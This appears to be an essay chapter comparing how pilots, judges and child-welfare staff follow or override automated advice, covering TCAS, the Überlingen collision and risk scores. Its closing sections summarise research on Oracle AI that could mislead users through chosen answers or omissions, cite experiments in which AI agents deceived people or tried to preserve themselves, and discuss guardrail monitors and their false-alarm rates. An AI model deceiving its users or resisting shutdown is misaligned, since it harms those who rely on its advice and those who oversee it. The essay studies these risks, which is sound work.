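The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last defence against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how it works. About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with the aircraft's altitude. The software projects each aircraft's path in a straight line. Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and start looking for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, they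 get a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, which is a spoken command such as "climb, climb". A green band on a dial shows how fast to climb or descend.

The software chooses the command by comparing a climb with a descent, assuming the pilot will react within five seconds. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, then the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

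Kuchar and Drumm say that regulators certified TCAS only as an advisory system largely because it can't detect everything that matters, including storms, high ground and the controller's instructions. Hospitals leave decisions to doctors for a similar reason.

### How often do pilots comply?

Pilots follow collision-avoidance commands far more often than doctors follow drug alerts, but less exactly than the designers assumed. Kuchar and Drumm examined commands to climb in the Boston area in 2005 and 2006. Pilots reacted within five seconds and reached the required climb rate in only 13% of cases. In another 63% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and in 24% they went the opposite way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the command.

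*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to score pilots' responses in two ways. Under the industry's standard criteria, 38% of pilots were complying after eight seconds and 34% were doing the opposite, according to the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. But those criteria could count pilots as doing the opposite if they were climbing fast when told to level off and were still slowing the climb eight seconds later. The second method allowed for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change course. Under that method, 55% of pilots complied fully and only 1% did the opposite. About 90% had at least begun to move in the right direction, including a few who overdid it. Compliance rates in aviation therefore depend on definitions as much as override rates in hospitals do.

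EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots, who had not followed 15% of the commands from their collision avoidance systems. The main reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that set off the command.

Pilots have a stronger incentive than doctors to decide correctly, since they may die if they are wrong. They also get very little practice at responding to commands in flight. Michalski and Drozdowski's data contain 1,256 initial commands in more than nine million flight hours, so a pilot flying 800 hours a year in that airspace would get one about every nine years. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, recommends regular simulator training in which the command comes as a surprise.

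The evidence that compliance helps is consistent but thin. In Michalski and Drozdowski's study of close encounters involving a command to climb, the vertical gap averaged 625 feet in the two cases where pilots complied and 297 feet in the 17 where they did not respond. Collisions are too rare for a similar comparison. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reports that the collision rate for passenger and cargo jets fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Experts widely credit TCAS with part of this drop, but radar, transponders and air traffic control also improved, and airlines did not use TCAS widely until the 1990s.

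### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs what happened. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the telephones and the visual collision warning.

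The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out that "it says 'climb'", but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS command, killing all 71 people on board.

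Both crews did what their airlines had trained them to do. The Russian aircraft's manual gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which could be read as giving the controller priority too, although the guide also told pilots to follow TCAS. The DHL crew's manual clearly required them to follow TCAS.

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan the year before. The crew of a Boeing 747 carrying 427 people followed a mistaken instruction to descend when their TCAS alert was to climb. The other jet was also descending, in line with its own TCAS alert. The 747's crew avoided the collision with a sudden dive that seriously injured nine people.

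ICAO strengthened its rules in November 2003. The current British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a TCAS command immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew leaves its assigned path to obey TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre.

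Making this advice nearly binding was sensible for two reasons. First, pilots can seldom tell a bad command from a good one in the time they have. By the break-even rule, if 99% of commands were right (an invented figure), a pilot would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong command as a right one to improve on obeying them all. Second, TCAS gives two crews complementary instructions, so if one crew ignores its instruction, it can be fatal for the other to obey. Drug alerts have no close equivalent to this risk, because a doctor who overrides an alert doesn't usually make it dangerous for a colleague to accept one.

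Collision-avoidance commands began as advice and became close to mandatory, and the autopilot on some aircraft can now carry them out. RASG-PA's *Use of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group, cites an estimate that pilots fly 40% to 50% of commands wrongly. It recommends that airlines with suitably equipped Airbus aircraft make the most of this autopilot mode.

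Katz and colleagues report that TCAS still produces many nuisance alerts in crowded airspace, especially near airports where pilots keep their distance from each other by sight. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a statistical model of encounters between aircraft to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

### Risk scores in court

Judges have more time than pilots, and they are free to disagree with a computer's risk score. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, based on facts such as age and criminal record. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note that states often adopted risk scores to reduce imprisonment, but that the effects depend crucially on how judges use them.

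Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail substantially but released only slightly more defendants. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The extra releases also led to more missed court dates and more crime before trial. After accounting for regional trends, the study found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

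The average can hide differences in how judges treat individual defendants. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges' discretion can therefore add bias even if the score treats both defendants alike.

Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety. An abstract of the work in Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021) reports that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter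 ones. It also reports racial disparities in the scores themselves.

Stevenson and Doleac explain in their 2019 working paper that one way judges departed from the risk score was by being lenient towards young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the score rates them as high-risk, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may agree completely with its prediction. Drug alerts mostly serve the same goal as doctors, which is to avoid harming the patient. In court, an override may reflect a different goal, so researchers can't tell whether it was a mistake by checking whether the person reoffended.

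A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives more direct evidence on accuracy. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared bail cases in which the judge saw a risk score with cases in which the judge didn't. Seeing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Using the score alone would have made them worse, whereas in Goh's diagnostic trial GPT-4 alone did better than the doctors. The bail trial covered one county and one scoring system, so it doesn't show that judges generally outperform algorithms.

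### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a score that estimates the child's risk from county records. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

Because of a software fault, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff incorrect scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. Staff changed their decisions after they began using the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

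This contrasts with the experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice. The most likely explanation is that the staff had another source of information. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) points out that they could look up the correct child welfare history, which the faulty software had miscalculated. They didn't need to know how the algorithm worked to notice that a score didn't fit the family's record.

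The study measured errors against the corrected score, not against what later happened to the child. It therefore shows that staff could partly compensate for bad data, but not that their judgments were more accurate than a working model's scores. If the records themselves had been wrong, staff and software would probably have made the same mistake. Staff also chose how to respond to each case, so the study was not a controlled experiment.

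The county kept the tool, and the debate shifted to racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of staff decisions with what the algorithm would have done alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 20% for the algorithm and 9% for the staff. Interviews suggested that staff looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for things the score missed. In Kentucky, by contrast, some of the disparity came from the overrides. So we can't tell whether results will be fairer just from knowing that people may override the computer. The smaller gap also doesn't prove that staff chose the right children, because we would need to know what happened to those they did not investigate.

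### What differs between the fields

| | Drug alert | Collision warning | Risk score in court | Hotline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds to minutes | 15 to 35 seconds | Minutes to weeks | Minutes to hours |
| Checking the advice | Often easy, from the chart | Almost impossible | Inputs are easy to check, the prediction is not | Inputs are easy to check, the prediction is not |
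| Feedback | Slow, and usually absent | Within a minute, but very rarely | Months or years later, mainly for people released | Slow, mainly for families that come back to the agency's attention |
| Serious harm | Rare | Extremely rare | Reoffending is common, serious violence is rarer | Severe injury is rare |
| Who is blamed | Usually the doctor | The crew, who may also die | The judge, mainly for a harmful release | Staff and agency, mainly for missed abuse |

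Independent information seems to matter more than time in helping people use advice well. Judges have far more time than pilots, yet the scores brought no detectable benefit in Virginia. Hotline staff could compare the score with the family's record, but a pilot who looks out of the window may see the wrong aircraft. Doctors are in between because they can easily check an interaction alert but not a missing recommendation.

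In court and on the hotline, mistakes of leniency are easier to see than mistakes of caution. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can identify a jailed person who would have stayed out of trouble. Hotline staff face the same imbalance when they decide whether to investigate. Both groups therefore have a reason to accept advice to be cautious and reject advice to be lenient, whatever its quality. Malpractice law gives doctors a similar reason to heed warnings.

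### Powerful AI that only answers questions

Some researchers hope to make very capable AI safe by confining it to advice. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analyse "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They worry that a system much more intelligent than people could have flawed goals and great power to pursue them. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. For example, it could choose answers that persuade people to advance its goals.

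An oracle trying to mislead its users would choose the errors they were least likely to catch, and might rely on omissions. That danger differs from the planted and accidental errors in research on automation bias, and from the complaint that the "Greek Oracle" model of medical diagnosis left doctors passive. If experienced radiologists often fail to reject an honest mistake, people would probably do worse against deliberate deception, but the medical evidence can't show how much worse.

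*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that the main danger comes from agents, systems that plan and pursue goals, and cites experiments in which such systems deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. It proposes "Scientist AI", which is meant to have no goals of its own and therefore no motive to deceive, whereas an oracle is defined by its lack of means to act. Scientist AI would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with estimates of its uncertainty.

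If developers can build it, this would deal with deliberate manipulation, which users can't reliably prevent by being careful. It wouldn't stop people from misusing honest advice. Showing how uncertain the advice is should help, as the traffic lights did in the trial with ChatGPT, but only if the estimates are accurate and people pay attention to them.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents are about to do. A guardrail that blocks any action with too high a probability of harm goes beyond advising and is closer to a hard stop. Like a sepsis alert, it can produce mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to catch is rare. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail has 99% sensitivity and specificity. It blocks 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1%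 of its blocks are correct. The false alarms may matter little if the agent can try another approach, but alert fatigue becomes a serious risk if a person has to review every block.

It may also be hard to keep restricting an AI to advice. Airbus automated the response to collision warnings because pilots often responded badly, and the same reasoning will apply wherever people respond to good advice slowly or wrongly. Automation was easy to defend for collision warnings because the computer's action is narrow and lasts less than a minute. If an AI that advises on everything were allowed to act on its advice, its actions would not be limited in this way.

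### Can people provide the oversight?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. Green argues that people can't do what the policies ask, because research shows that they struggle to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe. An agency can then buy a questionable system on the understanding that staff will catch its mistakes, and blame the staff when they don't.

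The first objection is too broad if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. The hotline staff noticed faulty scores, and the Wisconsin judge did better than the algorithm would have done alone. People may also be involved in the decision for reasons other than accuracy. A defendant can argue with a judge about what sentence would be fair, and a judge can treat youth as a reason for mercy even though it raises the risk score.

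But these replies don't justify a policy that merely requires a person to make the final decision. The hotline staff succeeded in conditions that such a policy doesn't guarantee, including access to the underlying records and permission to disagree. The second objection also applies to the US exemption for decision support software, which doesn't depend on whether doctors actually review the advice.

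Green proposes moving the burden from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public or its representatives approved the system. This could delay useful tools. Evidence from a trial may also not hold once staff are busy or the software changes, so agencies would need to keep measuring how well the oversight works after approval.

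Aviation already does much of this. After Überlingen, regulators rewrote contradictory manuals, and researchers used radar to look for other crews flying against their commands. Kuchar and Drumm describe another problem this work exposed. The software treated the Russian crew as climbing, as instructed, so it never reversed its commands when both aircraft descended. A revised version published in 2008 made such reversals possible. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to start giving member airlines compliance figures from their own flight data in 2025.
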